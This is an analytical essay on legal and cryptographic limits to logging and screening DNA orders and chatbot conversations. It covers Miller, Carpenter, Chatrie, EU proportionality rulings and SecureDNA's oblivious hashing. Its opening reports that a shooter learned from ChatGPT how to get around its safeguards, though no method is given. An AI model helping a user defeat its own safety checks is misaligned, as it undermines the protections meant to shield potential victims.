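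In September an American journalist published some of the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT, which showed that the shooter had learned from it how to get around its safeguards, according to Vennavally-Rao's *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (2026). British Columbia's attorney general then asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026).

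The two complaints have different remedies. If the problem was that OpenAI kept quiet, the remedy is to send the police more information about users. If the problem was that the chatbot helped a user defeat its safeguards, OpenAI can fix the chatbot without telling anyone about its users.

The case for reporting is strong, because trained staff had read the messages and found them alarming enough to close the account. A standard based on imminent danger would miss many people like this shooter, who attacked eight months later. Nobody can know whether a report would have prevented the attack. Police had already visited the shooter's home over mental health concerns, and had once taken guns and later returned them. An officer who also knew about the messages might have acted differently, or might have had no legal ground to do more.

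A lower standard would also bring the police to many people who will never hurt anyone. Suppose a company closes 10,000 accounts a year for violent messages, and one of their owners will go on to kill. If the company reports them all, officers would have to visit about 27 people a day. Some of the other 9,999 may need help or have broken the law by making threats, but none would have killed anyone. Some visits would frighten teenagers who had written a violent story, and a few could go badly for people in a mental health crisis. People who learn of such visits may stop confiding in a chatbot that could have encouraged them to get help.

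Lawsuits could give AI companies the same reason to report too much that banks have, if victims' relatives and the government can sue a company for staying silent but users it reported without good reason can't sue. Legal protection for companies that follow a published procedure could ease the pressure here too.

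## What constitutional and data protection law allows

Banks, DNA suppliers and AI companies hold customer records that the police often want to see. Under US constitutional law, customers usually cannot object. In the European Union, a law that makes companies keep such records can be invalid even if the police have not read them.

### From the telephone booth to bank records

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. Police looking for evidence of a crime generally need a warrant. A judge may issue one only if there is probable cause, meaning a fair probability of finding evidence, and the warrant must describe what the police may search. These rules apply only if the police conduct counts as a "search", so most of the important cases are about what that word covers.

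In *Katz v. United States* (1967), FBI agents had recorded a gambler's calls with a device on the outside of a public telephone booth. In earlier cases, courts had mostly looked for a trespass, and the agents never entered the booth, but the Supreme Court held that they had carried out a search. Courts now ask whether the police intruded on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable.

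The Supreme Court did not extend this protection to bank records in *United States v. Miller* (1976). Treasury agents investigating Mitch Miller over an untaxed whiskey distillery used subpoenas, which do not require probable cause, to make two banks hand over his cheques and deposit slips, and the banks did not tell him. The Court held that Miller had no Fourth Amendment interest in the papers because they were the banks' own business records and he had given the banks the information voluntarily. Under this rule, known as the third-party doctrine, people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they hand to a business.

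Miller argued that the government was evading the Constitution by ordering banks, under the Bank Secrecy Act, to copy customers' cheques and then demanding the copies. The justices disagreed, and added that he would have had no claim even if the banks had acted solely as government agents. *Miller* is therefore the closest US precedent for a compulsory log of purchases. However, the justices noted in a footnote that the agents had used narrow subpoenas, and that the case did not involve officials making a wide-ranging inquiry into intimate matters at their own discretion.

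Three years later, in *Smith v. Maryland*, the Court applied the same reasoning to the numbers a robbery suspect had dialled from his home telephone. The government later relied on *Smith* to defend the NSA's collection of call records.

### Phone locations

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court held by five votes to four that police had searched a robbery suspect when they obtained seven days of his phone's location records from a mobile network. The majority declined to apply the third-party doctrine because location records are far more revealing than cheques or dialled numbers. It also reasoned that people do not really choose to share these records, because a phone creates them automatically and modern life is hard to manage without one.

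The Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) took this further. After a man robbed a Virginia credit union, police obtained a "geofence" warrant that required Google to identify phones within 150 metres of the building. Google first gave them an hour of anonymous data on 19 users, then two hours of data on nine of them, and finally three names, including Okello Chatrie's.

Six justices held on 29 June 2026 that the police had searched Chatrie's data. Justice Elena Kagan wrote the Court's opinion, which four others joined. The government argued that two hours of data reveal little and that Chatrie had chosen to switch on Google's location service. Kagan replied that even a short record can show a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally, and that the police could pick any two hours they liked from a complete archive. She noted that Google had pressed users to turn the service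 on without explaining how closely it would track them. The justices left the warrant's validity to a lower court and did not question warrantless searches in emergencies. Google had meanwhile moved the data onto users' own phones, so it says it can no longer answer such warrants.

Justice Neil Gorsuch reached the same result by treating the location history as Chatrie's property, since he could edit it, delete it and keep others out. Justice Samuel Alito, in dissent, asked whether the police now need a warrant for somebody's Amazon purchases. He thought the third-party doctrine still covered such records but doubted that it would continue to. Orin Kerr, a law professor who filed a brief supporting the government, commented in Stanford Law School's *Stanford’s Orin Kerr on Court’s Decision Requiring Warrant for Google Location Data* (2026) that people may now have more constitutional privacy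 on their phones than in their homes. TeachPrivacy, Solove's blog, welcomed the change as part of the third-party doctrine's "slow death". But Kagan distinguished bank records from location data and did not overrule *Miller*, so lower courts still have to follow it.

### The rights of the seller

A business can sometimes refuse an inspection even when its customers have no right to object. Los Angeles required hotels to record guests' details and show the register to any police officer on request, and refusing was punishable by up to six months in jail. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down the inspection rule by five votes to four.

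*City of Los Angeles v. Patel* concerned administrative searches, which check that businesses follow the rules (Little, *An “opportunity for precompliance review” is constitutionally required for most government inspection*). Officials do not need probable cause, but the business must be able to ask a neutral decision-maker to review the demand before it faces a penalty. The review can be quick and simple, and the police may guard the hotel register in the meantime if they suspect that the owner will tamper with it. According to Stanford Law School's *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the city lost the deterrent effect of being able to inspect registers at any time without a reason. The hotels had not challenged the duty to keep the register, and no guest was a party to the case.

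The Court has recognised four "closely regulated" industries that the government may inspect without this review: firearms dealing, liquor sales, mining and car junkyards. The government might argue that DNA synthesis should be a fifth because of the harm a dangerous order could do. Suppliers could answer that almost everything they make is harmless and that the industry has little history of binding regulation.

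### When a private check counts as the state's

The Fourth Amendment restricts the government, so a supplier that screens orders on its own initiative may tell the FBI what it finds. The amendment also applies to private screening if the government is behind it. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court considered federal rules that required railways to test staff for drugs and alcohol after serious accidents and permitted tests in some other cases. The Court treated even the optional tests as the government's, because officials had removed the legal obstacles, made clear that they wanted the tests and asked for access to the results. It upheld the tests as reasonable because they served safety rather than prosecution.

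A law that compels DNA firms to screen orders would probably turn their checks into government action, while an AI company that chooses to scan conversations would still be acting privately. For example, US law requires online services to report child abuse images they discover but not to look for them, which helps prosecutors argue that the services' scanning is private.

A government check that can reveal only illegal goods may not count as a search under the Fourth Amendment. The US Supreme Court has said this of a drug dog sniffing luggage. This reasoning applies poorly to DNA screening, because many sequences of concern are legal to own and a match will usually reveal lawful research.

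### The European test

EU judges begin their review earlier, with the duty to keep the records. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, reviews such duties under the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects private life and personal data. An intrusion must be suitable for its aim, necessary and not excessive. Lawyers call this test proportionality.

In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice struck down an EU law that made telecoms companies record who contacted whom, when and from where, and keep the data for between six months and two years. The judges accepted that the records could help fight serious crime, even though criminals could find other ways to communicate. But they objected that the law covered practically the whole population, including people with no connection to any crime. It let police see the data without approval from a court or independent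 body, and gave no objective basis for choosing how long to keep it.

Governments then asked whether they could impose similar duties under national law. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), a case that French digital rights groups had helped to bring, the court allowed a government to order the retention of everyone's traffic and location data only if:

- the country faces a serious threat to national security that is genuine and either present or foreseeable;
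- the order lasts no longer than strictly necessary, though the government may renew it if the threat persists;
- a court or independent body can check that these conditions hold, and its decision binds the government.

Serious crime justifies less data retention than a threat to national security does. To fight serious crime, governments may order companies to retain data on particular groups or places, or to "freeze" data they already hold once an investigation begins. They may also require companies to retain basic identity data on all customers. The court confirmed this distinction in 2022, in a case that began with an Irish murder conviction, when it held that even a particularly serious crime is not in itself a threat to national security.

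The 2022 ruling on air passenger records, *Ligue des droits humains*, concerns something closer to a register of purchases. An EU law requires airlines to send booking data to national offices, which search it for terrorists and serious criminals. When staff reviewed the automated matches from 2018 and 2019, they found that at least five out of six people had been wrongly flagged. The court still upheld the law, but only by reading strict limits into it.

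| Limit on air passenger records | Equivalent for DNA orders |
|---|---|
| Use only against terrorism and serious crime with an objective link to air travel | Use only against serious crime involving synthetic DNA |
| Comparison only with databases of wanted people and objects | No comparison of buyers with general police files |
| Criteria set in advance, without self-learning software, and human review of each match | A fixed list of sequences, and staff who check each flag |
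| No storage beyond six months unless there is objective evidence of a risk | Early deletion of orders that raised no concern |
| Approval by a court or independent body for later police requests, except in urgent cases | The same approval before police can see a named order |

### What the GDPR adds

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, governs how suppliers handle information about identifiable people. They must collect it for specified purposes, may not reuse it in ways incompatible with those purposes, and may not keep it in identifiable form longer than those purposes require. National law can override some of these rules for public security, but it must be necessary and proportionate. A separate directive applies once the police hold the data. Neither law protects a company's secrets as such. An order from a drug firm is personal data only so far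 as it concerns a named employee.

The GDPR also gives people the right not to face decisions with legal or similarly serious effects that are based solely on automated processing. A law may authorise such decisions if it provides safeguards. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that a German credit agency's score could count as an automated decision if lenders relied heavily on it. An automated screening result for a DNA order might count too if suppliers always followed it, at least where a researcher's project depended on the order.

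### A national log that police can search at will

Suppose a law requires every DNA supplier to send each order's sequence, date and customer name to a national database. Records stay in the database for eight years, and any police officer may search them for any crime. At 10 million orders a year, the database would eventually hold 80 million orders. Such a law would go well beyond the US policy of November 2026, under which suppliers keep their own records.

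A US court would first ask whether the log counts as a search of the customers at all. Under *Miller* it does not, because they gave the information to a supplier, even though a statute compelled the supplier to record it. The customers' best reply is that a sequence resembles a location history more than a cheque. Eight years of sequences could expose most of a laboratory's unpublished ideas, and sometimes a patient's inherited illness if a doctor had ordered DNA matching the patient's genes. Molecular biologists can hardly avoid ordering DNA, although most other people never need to. The sequence may also be the customer's own design, much like the emails and documents that Kagan said users reasonably regard as theirs. But a supplier has to use the sequence to make the product, while Google only stores a document.

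If the customers persuaded the court, the government would have to show that searching the log without a warrant was reasonable. It would probably fail, because the police could use the log for any crime. In *City of Indianapolis v. Edmond* (2000), the Supreme Court rejected roadblocks whose main purpose was ordinary crime control, but said that a suitable roadblock to stop an imminent terrorist attack would almost certainly be lawful. Limiting the log to biological attacks would therefore greatly strengthen the government's case. Suppliers could also demand the neutral review that the Los Angeles hotels won, at least if the law punished them for withholding records.

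Under current law, the government would probably win a challenge over names and dates but might lose one over unrestricted searches of whole sequences. A government loss might not help people already convicted with the help of the log, because the Supreme Court has allowed prosecutors to use evidence that officers gathered in good faith under a statute that judges later found unconstitutional. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) similarly predicts that, because the police relied on a warrant, Chatrie himself will gain nothing from his victory.

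In the EU, the same log would almost certainly be unlawful. Storing the data and each police search of it are separate intrusions. The log would pass the first part of the test, because it could help investigators even if some attackers bought DNA abroad. It would fail on necessity, because it would keep everyone's orders for eight years, allow searches for minor crimes and require no independent approval. The government could argue that far fewer people order DNA than use a telephone, and that DNA orders do not reveal whom people meet or where they sleep. At most, that argument might justify a narrower log with a shorter retention period.

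### A log that opens only after an attack

A law might let the police search the log only after a biological attack, to find out who had ordered DNA resembling the germ's. This search would work like a geofence warrant, because it would start with an event and look for the people connected to it. Most of the people it found would probably be innocent researchers who study the same organism.

If *Miller* governs, US customers would still have no constitutional claim. The restriction to attacks would exist only in the statute, so Congress could remove it with an ordinary vote. If a court extended *Chatrie* to sequences, the police would need a warrant, though they could probably proceed without one as long as the attacker might still release more of the germ. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson's concurring opinion suggests how to write the warrant. She objected that the geofence warrant let officers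 decide whose data to examine more closely and whose names to obtain. The officers had first asked for further data and account details on all 19 users, and narrowed the list only because Google insisted. For a DNA log, a judge could approve a search that returned matching orders without names, and then decide which customers the police could identify.

European judges would look more favourably on the searches but might still reject the log. The Court of Justice held in 2022 that strict rules on access cannot make a general duty to retain phone data lawful, because the retention is a separate intrusion. To use the national security exception, a government would need solid grounds for thinking that a biological attack was a real and foreseeable threat, and such grounds are harder to produce before an attack than after one. It could cite AI's growing help to biologists and Anthropic's five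 reported cases, though a court might want evidence about its own country. The exception can also become routine, as in France, which has used it repeatedly since 2021 to order a year of general phone-data retention.

A freeze order would be legally safer than requiring suppliers to keep purchase records for eight years. Suppliers would keep records only as long as they needed them for business and ordinary screening, and after an attack the government could require them to preserve whatever they still had. A freeze order would miss an attacker who had bought the DNA years earlier, and catching such attackers is the main reason for the eight-year requirement.

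### Should the third-party doctrine yield?

The usual argument against the third-party doctrine is that people cannot accept a risk they have no real chance to avoid. Burdette (2026) therefore wants the Supreme Court to adjust the doctrine using two factors from *Carpenter*, how inescapable the disclosure is and how automatic. Justice Thurgood Marshall made a similar objection in his *Smith* dissent. The argument is especially strong against a compulsory DNA log. Before the Bank Secrecy Act, Miller could at least have looked for a bank that kept fewer records, but a law covering every supplier would leave customers no such option. The government would be compelling the disclosure and then using it to argue that the customer had given up any claim to privacy.

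Kerr gave the best-known defence in *The Case for the Third-Party Doctrine* (2009). He argued that without the doctrine, criminals could use businesses to hide the parts of a crime that they once had to commit in public. For example, a poisoner who once risked being seen in a shop can now order online from home. The doctrine lets the police recover roughly the evidence they would have had before. It also gives them a clear rule, because an officer knows in advance that a business record needs no warrant. Police often need such records to establish probable cause, so a warrant requirement could end some investigations before they began.

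The argument about hiding supports access to a suspect's orders better than it supports a log of everyone's, because no shop assistant could have remembered eight years of purchases by every customer in the country. Kerr later argued that judges adjust Fourth Amendment rules to restore the balance when technology gives police or criminals a large advantage, and by that reasoning a national log could call for more protection. His point about clarity is harder to answer. *Chatrie* already leaves officers unsure about purchases that people make on their phones, and a special rule for DNA would add another distinction. A rule that required a warrant for sequences but not for names and dates would at least be easy to follow, and the emergency exception would still let investigators act at once during an outbreak.

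Alito prefers to leave such rules largely to legislatures, which can write them in more detail than judges can. Congress responded to *Miller* within two years with the Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978, which generally requires federal agencies to notify bank customers when seeking their records and gives customers a chance to object. Customers get neither protection when a bank files a suspicion report.

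## Screening orders without reading them

Cryptography can limit what the records of DNA orders reveal, in addition to any limits that courts and legislatures place on who reads them. SecureDNA, a free system that an international group of biologists and cryptographers launched in late 2022, lets a supplier check whether an order contains a sequence of concern without showing the order to anyone outside the firm. Its designers include Kevin Esvelt and two of the inventors of the RSA encryption method, Ronald Rivest and Adi Shamir.

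Orders reveal unpublished research. Under NSTM-6, even a company that buys a new benchtop machine to keep its designs private will usually need a screener's permission for each job. The people who maintain the list of dangerous sequences also want to keep some entries secret, mainly a few newly discovered hazards that are not yet widely known.

### Why a simple fingerprint is not enough

A fingerprint, or hash, is a number that software calculates from data. The same data always give the same number, and nobody can run the calculation backwards to recover the data. A supplier could therefore fingerprint an order and send only the fingerprint to a screener, who would compare it with fingerprints of the listed sequences.

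Sending a screener fingerprints of DNA orders instead of the sequences doesn't keep the orders secret, because sequences are easy to guess. Biologists have published vast numbers of genes, and a curious employee of the screener could fingerprint them all and look for matches among the orders. Anyone with a copy of the fingerprinted list could read it the same way. SecureDNA checks stretches as short as 30 letters. Only 4³⁰ such stretches exist, about 1.15 billion billion, so hardware that calculates 10 trillion fingerprints a second could try them all in about 32 hours.

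A keyed fingerprint also depends on a secret number, the key, so nobody without the key can test guesses. But somebody has to hold it, and a supplier with the key could test guesses against the list, while a screener could test them against the orders. Oblivious hashing avoids having to choose between these two risks. The key holder helps calculate the fingerprint without seeing the data, and the data holder gets the result without seeing the key.

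### Blinding an order

Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*, worked out the procedure partly from the source code, because the written descriptions left out too much. For a stretch of DNA x, the keyed fingerprint is H(x)^k, where H is a function that turns x into a number and k is the secret key. The supplier's software obtains it in five steps:

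1. It cuts the order into short overlapping stretches and calculates H(x) for each.
2. It picks a random number b and sends H(x)^b to a key server.
3. The key server raises this number to the power k and returns H(x)^(bk).
4. The supplier's software removes b, which leaves H(x)^k.
5. It sends H(x)^k to a separate database of keyed fingerprints, which returns whether the list contains a match.

Suppose that H(x) is 4, b is 3 and k is 5, and that every calculation keeps only the remainder after division by 23.

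| Step | Calculation | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier blinds the number 4 | 4³ = 64 | 18 |
| The key server applies its key | 18⁵ = 1,889,568 | 3 |
| The supplier removes the blinding | 3⁴ = 81 | 12 |
| Check: the keyed fingerprint calculated directly | 4⁵ = 1,024 | 12 |

The supplier removes b by raising the result to the power 4. In this arithmetic the powers of 4 repeat every 11 steps, and 3 × 4 = 12 is one more than 11, so the exponents 3 and 4 cancel out.

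The key server's operator sees only the number 18. It could have come from 4 with b = 3, but also from 2 with b = 6 or from 9 with b = 10. Each of the ten possible starting numbers gives 18 for exactly one value of b, so the operator could not tell which one the supplier had, even with unlimited computing power. To find k, the supplier would have to work it out from the 18 it sent and the 3 it got back. This is quick with numbers below 23, but today's computers cannot do it with numbers as large as SecureDNA's.

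Anyone who stole the key could test guesses again, so the designers split it among several servers, using a method that Shamir published in 1979. It hides the key as the starting point of a line. For example, the line 5 + 4i, with remainders after division by 11, gives server 1 the share 9, server 2 the share 2 and server 3 the share 6. Any two shares determine the line and therefore the key, 5, but a single share fits every possible key. If the supplier sends 18 to servers 1 and 2, they return the remainders of 18⁹ and 18² after division by 23, which are 12 and 2. The supplier squares the first and divides by the second to get 72, which leaves 3. A single server with the whole key would have returned the same number, so nobody has to put the key together.

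If the database finds a match, the supplier can tell the customer which stretch of DNA matched, which organism it comes from and why that organism is dangerous. Sherman and colleagues point out that these details could themselves be harmful. SecureDNA's team told them that customers and suppliers demand the information, and that the system treats new hazards differently. The explanation improves due process for honest customers. A biologist who knows which stretch matched can explain what it is for, whereas a bank customer never hears about a suspicion report.

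### When a correct match is still a false alarm

SecureDNA's developers tested the system's performance and specificity (how well it avoids flagging harmless DNA) on 67 million base pairs, or letters of double-stranded DNA, made by suppliers in the United States, Europe and China. Chance matches should be rare, because fingerprints match only identical stretches and there are so many possible 30-letter stretches. Even a list with a billion entries would match a random stretch only about once in a billion tries.

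But a system that identifies the DNA correctly can still raise a false alarm about the customer, such as a vaccine developer who orders part of a dangerous virus. If 1% of 10 million orders a year came from such researchers, SecureDNA would flag 100,000 orders without misidentifying any sequences, as many as the hypothetical screen that wrongly flagged 1% of orders. Better matching cannot remove these false alarms, because they come from the many people with good reasons to study dangerous organisms.

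A trial on ordinary DNA orders can show how often the system interferes with honest customers, but not what share of malicious orders it would catch, because very few ordinary orders, if any, are malicious.

Private matching also makes variants of listed sequences harder to detect. The usual software, which *CRC-Screen* (2026) describes, searches for sequences similar to those on a list, so it can recognise close relatives of listed ones. Fingerprints match only identical stretches, so SecureDNA's curators have to add likely variants to the list beforehand, and they change the selection regularly. *CRC-Screen* adds two other signals to the similarity search to recognise hazards unlike those already on file. Such software has to read the order. A supplier can run it on its own computers without disclosing the order to outsiders, but every supplier then holds a copy of the software and its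 reference data, which an attacker might steal.

Fingerprints help only where a list of exact items exists. They suit DNA orders but would do little for rented computing or chatbot conversations, where software has to estimate what a customer intends.

### What others can still see

SecureDNA hides an order from the screener, but not from the supplier, who has to read the sequence to make the DNA. Suppliers also still check who their customers are, as one explains in The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*.

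| Information | Who can see it |
|---|---|
| The full sequence, and the customer's name, address and payment | The supplier |
| Which supplier is asking, when, and about how many stretches | Operators of the key servers and the database |
| Whether two orders share a stretch | The database's operator |
| A match, and what it matched | The database's operator, the supplier and usually the customer |
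| The list of sequences that a researcher may order | The biosafety officer who approved it and, when the researcher uses it, the database's operator |

The number of stretches reveals roughly how long an order is. An order of 1,500 letters contains 1,471 overlapping stretches of 30. Length alone reveals little, but a competitor might be interested in a steady rise in one supplier's requests.

An operator who kept the requests could learn more by comparing them. The supplier removes the random number b before the fingerprint reaches the database, so the same stretch always produces the same fingerprint until the team changes the key. The operator could therefore see that customers of two suppliers were working on the same gene, but not which gene. To find out, the operator could submit a gene of interest as an ordinary user and look for its fingerprints among the old requests. Query limits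 make it slow to try thousands of genes, but not to try one. The simplest protection is to delete each request once the database has returned its result, and to change the key often.

Customers with their own benchtop machines benefit most from this design because they act as their own supplier, so no other firm needs to see the sequence. The company that feared losing control of its designs could have its machine request permission for each job, revealing little more than the job's length and time.

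### Exemption tokens

An exemption token is a signed digital permit that lets an approved researcher order a listed sequence. The researcher applies to a biosafety officer, who signs a token that specifies the permitted sequences and the researcher's security device. When placing an order, the researcher includes the token and a one-time code from the device. The supplier's software fingerprints the order and the permitted sequences, then sends the fingerprints to the database with the token and code. After a separate service confirms the code, the database identifies which stretches of the order are on the list and which of those the token covers.

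One approval can therefore replace many conversations with suppliers. It also prevents the most predictable false alarms, since the vaccine developer has already explained the project to someone qualified to judge it. A token holder can issue a narrower token to someone else, so a professor with permission to order ten sequences can give a doctoral student permission to order one.

Researchers give up some privacy for this convenience. The database's operator receives the list of permitted sequences, which shows what the researcher is studying. The system emails the biosafety officer whenever somebody uses the token, and the token can name other people to notify. These messages help expose a stolen token, but several officials learn about each purchase as it happens. The system therefore gives the least privacy to scientists who work on the most dangerous organisms. That matches the difference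 in risk reasonably well, as long as the list contains only dangerous organisms.

The biologist who rents a bench in a community laboratory would not need a token to order his harmless enzyme. If he later ordered a listed sequence, he would need an approved officer to sign for it. If only universities had such officers, the tokens would exclude him just as the supplier's form did, however well the cryptography worked.

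### The 2025 security analysis

Sherman and colleagues, most of them at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, examined version 1.0.8 of SecureDNA, which has about 64,000 lines of code. They used software that systematically searches for ways an attacker could exploit the order and content of messages between computers, even if the underlying mathematics is sound.

Sherman and colleagues found a flaw in how the computers identified each other. The servers could not be sure who was querying them, although the supplier could be sure it had reached the right server. The flaw mainly affected the secrecy of the list. SecureDNA limits each supplier's daily queries so that nobody can uncover the list by repeated guessing, and that limit is weaker if one party can pose as another. Sherman and colleagues rated the risk as low because an attacker would first have needed to corrupt part of the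 system, and the team would probably have noticed the extra traffic. Version 1.1.0 fixes the flaw with about five lines of code. Experts had overlooked a similar flaw in a well-known security procedure from 1978 for 17 years.

Sherman and colleagues judged that the blinding protected the secrecy of orders well, even if the encryption of the internet connection failed. Some other protections were unfinished. The servers were designed to create the key together, but in practice one party still generated it, and the servers did not yet replace their shares periodically. Anyone who kept a copy of the whole key and could also read the database's requests could test guesses against customers' orders. Customers therefore still have to trust the SecureDNA Foundation, which runs the system, more than the design intends. The team said that a future version would have the servers create the key together.

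The team also relies heavily on monitoring to catch abuse, but Sherman and colleagues warn that good monitoring is expensive and hard to sustain for years. Outsiders cannot check the software the team uses, because it is unpublished. Finally, a large quantum computer could recover the key. The team doubted that a quantum-safe version would be fast enough, and pointed out that such a computer would also break the encryption on ordinary internet connections. The blinded numbers would still reveal nothing, but anyone who had stored the database's old requests could then start guessing.

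### Logs that stay sealed until an attack

GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) describes screening as a rare point of agreement among a wide coalition of science and technology experts. Supporters also want compulsory records, and the open letter of June 2026 asked for them. NSTM-6 will require suppliers to keep records for at least eight years. A sealed log would keep such records encrypted and make them readable only if several independent custodians agreed.

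In the simplest version, the supplier keeps an encrypted log of every order and splits the decryption key among five custodians, perhaps a court, a privacy regulator, a scientific academy, a public health agency and an industry body. Any three can open the log together. If each custodian has an independent 5% chance of being hacked or corrupted, the chance that at least three are compromised is about 0.12%. But when three custodians open the log to investigate an attack, they expose every order in it.

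A narrower version stores the keyed fingerprints of each order next to an encrypted name. After an outbreak, investigators would send the germ's sequence through the key servers and search the log for matching fingerprints. The custodians would then decrypt only the names attached to matching orders. This would be a software version of the two-stage search that a judge could approve for a DNA log, first for matching orders and then for names.

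The custodians would have to check that the sequence came from an outbreak, because the search would work equally well with a gene for an inherited illness or a rival company's product. The 0.12% figure assumes that the custodians are independent, so it means little if one statute can order all five to cooperate. A thief could also copy the sealed log and wait for the encryption to weaken, which is a serious concern for records meant to be kept for eight years or more. Under EU law, storing everybody's orders would need its own justification even if the log stayed sealed.

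A supplier that only needs to prove it screened its orders can keep much less data. Version 1.1.0 of SecureDNA has an optional mode in which the database returns a signed receipt that covers a fingerprint of the request and the result. An inspector could check these receipts without reading any orders. The receipts would not help the police find a buyer after an attack, so a government would have to decide whether it wants records to check suppliers or to trace customers.

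### Spotting split orders

Someone might divide a suspicious purchase among several suppliers so that no single firm sees all of it. The US Senate bill S. 3741 would make suppliers use "privacy-preserving mechanisms" to detect such split orders, according to Congress Docket, a site that summarises bills. The bill would also exempt customers' information from freedom of information requests, which would protect scientists from competitors but make it harder for journalists to learn how officials use it.

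The bill's summary does not specify a method. Each supplier could send keyed fingerprints to a shared service, together with a pseudonym for the customer. The service would raise an alarm only if pieces bought under one pseudonym added up to a large part of a listed sequence. *BISON* (2024), a research design for logging in to services, shows how to create such pseudonyms. As in SecureDNA, the user blinds a value, the server applies its key, and the user removes the blinding.

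Such a service would have to store fragments from every customer for months, which would make it a register of people who buy DNA, though one without names. A supplier that gained access to the service and knew who had placed one order could link that customer to the rest of their orders. Colleagues who share a project would also have different pseudonyms, so the service would not link their orders. Grouping customers by institution would solve that problem but cause false alarms at universities where many people study the same virus.

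The method might suit simpler limits better. A shared pharmacy system could add up how much cold medicine each pseudonymous customer had bought in 30 days and refuse a sale above the legal limit, without giving the police a searchable log of names.

### Permits without a name

Blinding can also produce a permit that proves someone is eligible without revealing who they are. Suppose a safety body approves amateur and independent biologists. One biologist's computer picks a random serial number t, for which H(t) is 4, and blinds it to 18. The body checks his passport and training, applies its key and returns 3. His computer removes the blinding and stores 12. When he later places an order, he shows t and 12. The body confirms that 4⁵ leaves a remainder of 12, so it must have issued the permit. But its files contain only 18, which could be the blinded form of any permit it has issued, so it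 cannot tell whose permit this is. It records t as used so that nobody can use the permit again.

This would protect him from unequal treatment as well as from exposure. The supplier would learn that he had passed the same test as a professor, but not that he lacked a university post, had an unfamiliar surname or used a private email address.

For DNA, the benefit is limited because the supplier still needs a delivery address and a payment. NSTM-6 also requires suppliers to verify their customers, and a nameless permit probably could not replace that check. The permit could still keep the customer's name from the screener and from any shared service that looks for split orders. But if a customer's permits cannot be linked to each other, the shared service cannot add up that customer's purchases, so regulators would have to choose between detecting patterns in purchases and preventing anyone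 from tracing them.

Nameless permits fit online services better. The student who writes about attacks on AI models could prove that a university had vetted her without the AI company having to attach her legal name to every question. The company would lose some protection, because she could lend the permit to a friend and banned users would be harder to keep out. It could reduce lending by tying permits to a physical device, as SecureDNA's exemption tokens do.

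These techniques are at very different stages of development.

| Technique | Main purpose | Maturity |
|---|---|---|
| Oblivious hashing of orders | Hides orders from the screener and the list from suppliers | In use since 2022, with an outside security analysis in 2025 |
| Exemption tokens | Let approved researchers order listed sequences | Part of SecureDNA |
| Signed screening receipts | Prove that a supplier screened an order | Optional in SecureDNA 1.1.0 |
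| Sealed logs | Allow tracing after an attack | Old and proven components, but still a design for DNA orders |
| Private detection of split orders | Finds purchases divided among suppliers | Proposed in a US bill, without a settled method |
| Permits without a name | Prove eligibility and hide identity | Websites use similar tokens to tell people from bots, but DNA suppliers would need a new system |

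### The lesson from scanning phones

Cryptographers have had a similar argument about scanning photos on phones. In August 2021 Apple proposed that iPhones check photos against fingerprints of known child abuse images before uploading the photos to its cloud storage. Cryptography would prevent Apple from seeing any photos until there were about thirty matches, and then it would see only the matching ones. In *Bugs in our Pockets*, Abelson, Anderson and 12 other security experts (2021) accepted that Apple had used top talent but still rejected the plan.

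Their main objection applies to any private matching system, because the mathematics works for any list. They argue that only policy keeps governments from using such a scanner to find other material. In the small example, SecureDNA's database looks for the number 12. If an official adds the fingerprint of another gene, the supplier's software runs as before and nobody outside can read the new entry. A list that began with pandemic viruses could grow to include a patented gene, a modified crop that a ministry dislikes or a sequence from politically disputed research.

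Abelson and colleagues think keeping a list secret is incompatible with accountability. Apple had tried to limit this problem by accepting only images that child safety organisations in two jurisdictions had supplied. The researchers replied that two governments can collude, and that Apple could drop the rule under pressure. Apple had already moved its Chinese users' cloud data to centres under a state-owned company and removed an opposition voting app from its Russian store. China's Green Dam software shows how quickly a scanner can go beyond its declared purpose. The government required it on new computers from 2009 as a pornography filter, but it also searched for terms such as "Falun Gong", the name of a banned spiritual movement, and reported them to the authorities.

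They also value the expense of searching because it makes the police choose their targets. The average American wiretap cost $119,000 in 2020. Private matching makes it very cheap to search everybody and gives honest people less reason to complain, which could make each extension easier to pass.

Supporters of DNA screening can reply that *Bugs in our Pockets* is about private devices and objects mainly to a scanner that works against the owner inside the owner's phone. A DNA order goes to a supplier that must read it anyway, and blinding keeps anyone else from reading it. Rivest evidently sees a difference, since he helped write the paper and design SecureDNA. This reply is much weaker for benchtop machines, which stand in the owner's laboratory and will not work without outside permission.

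A DNA screen can also detect only DNA, so nobody can turn it into a search for political photographs, and even its worst extension would affect far fewer people than a scanner on every phone. Abelson and colleagues themselves give the software that stops copiers from reproducing banknotes as an example of a system with a properly limited purpose. But new biological threats appear more often than new banknotes, so DNA screeners have to update their list regularly, and each update is a chance to add something else.

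Scanning for images is also less exact than screening DNA. Apple designed its fingerprints to match pictures that looked alike, and within 48 hours of the code's publication people had made harmless images whose fingerprints matched those of other images. SecureDNA's fingerprints match only identical stretches of DNA, so someone could not easily disguise one sequence as another.

Customers might also notice an improper entry, because a biologist whose harmless order fails learns which stretch of the sequence caused the problem and can protest. But this works only if the system stops the order. A government could have the system report certain sequences and let the orders through, and no customer would find out.

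Publishing most of the list would answer the objection more fully. SecureDNA's team told Sherman and colleagues that keeping the list secret is not very important, partly because public documents already describe most known hazards. Suppliers could download the published part and check orders on their own computers, so no outsider would learn even the length of an order. Any scientist could also look for entries that do not belong. Oblivious hashing would then be necessary only for the few new hazards and for the choice of variants. Sherman and colleagues disagree and consider secrecy a major goal, but they accept that much simpler designs would be possible if the list were public.

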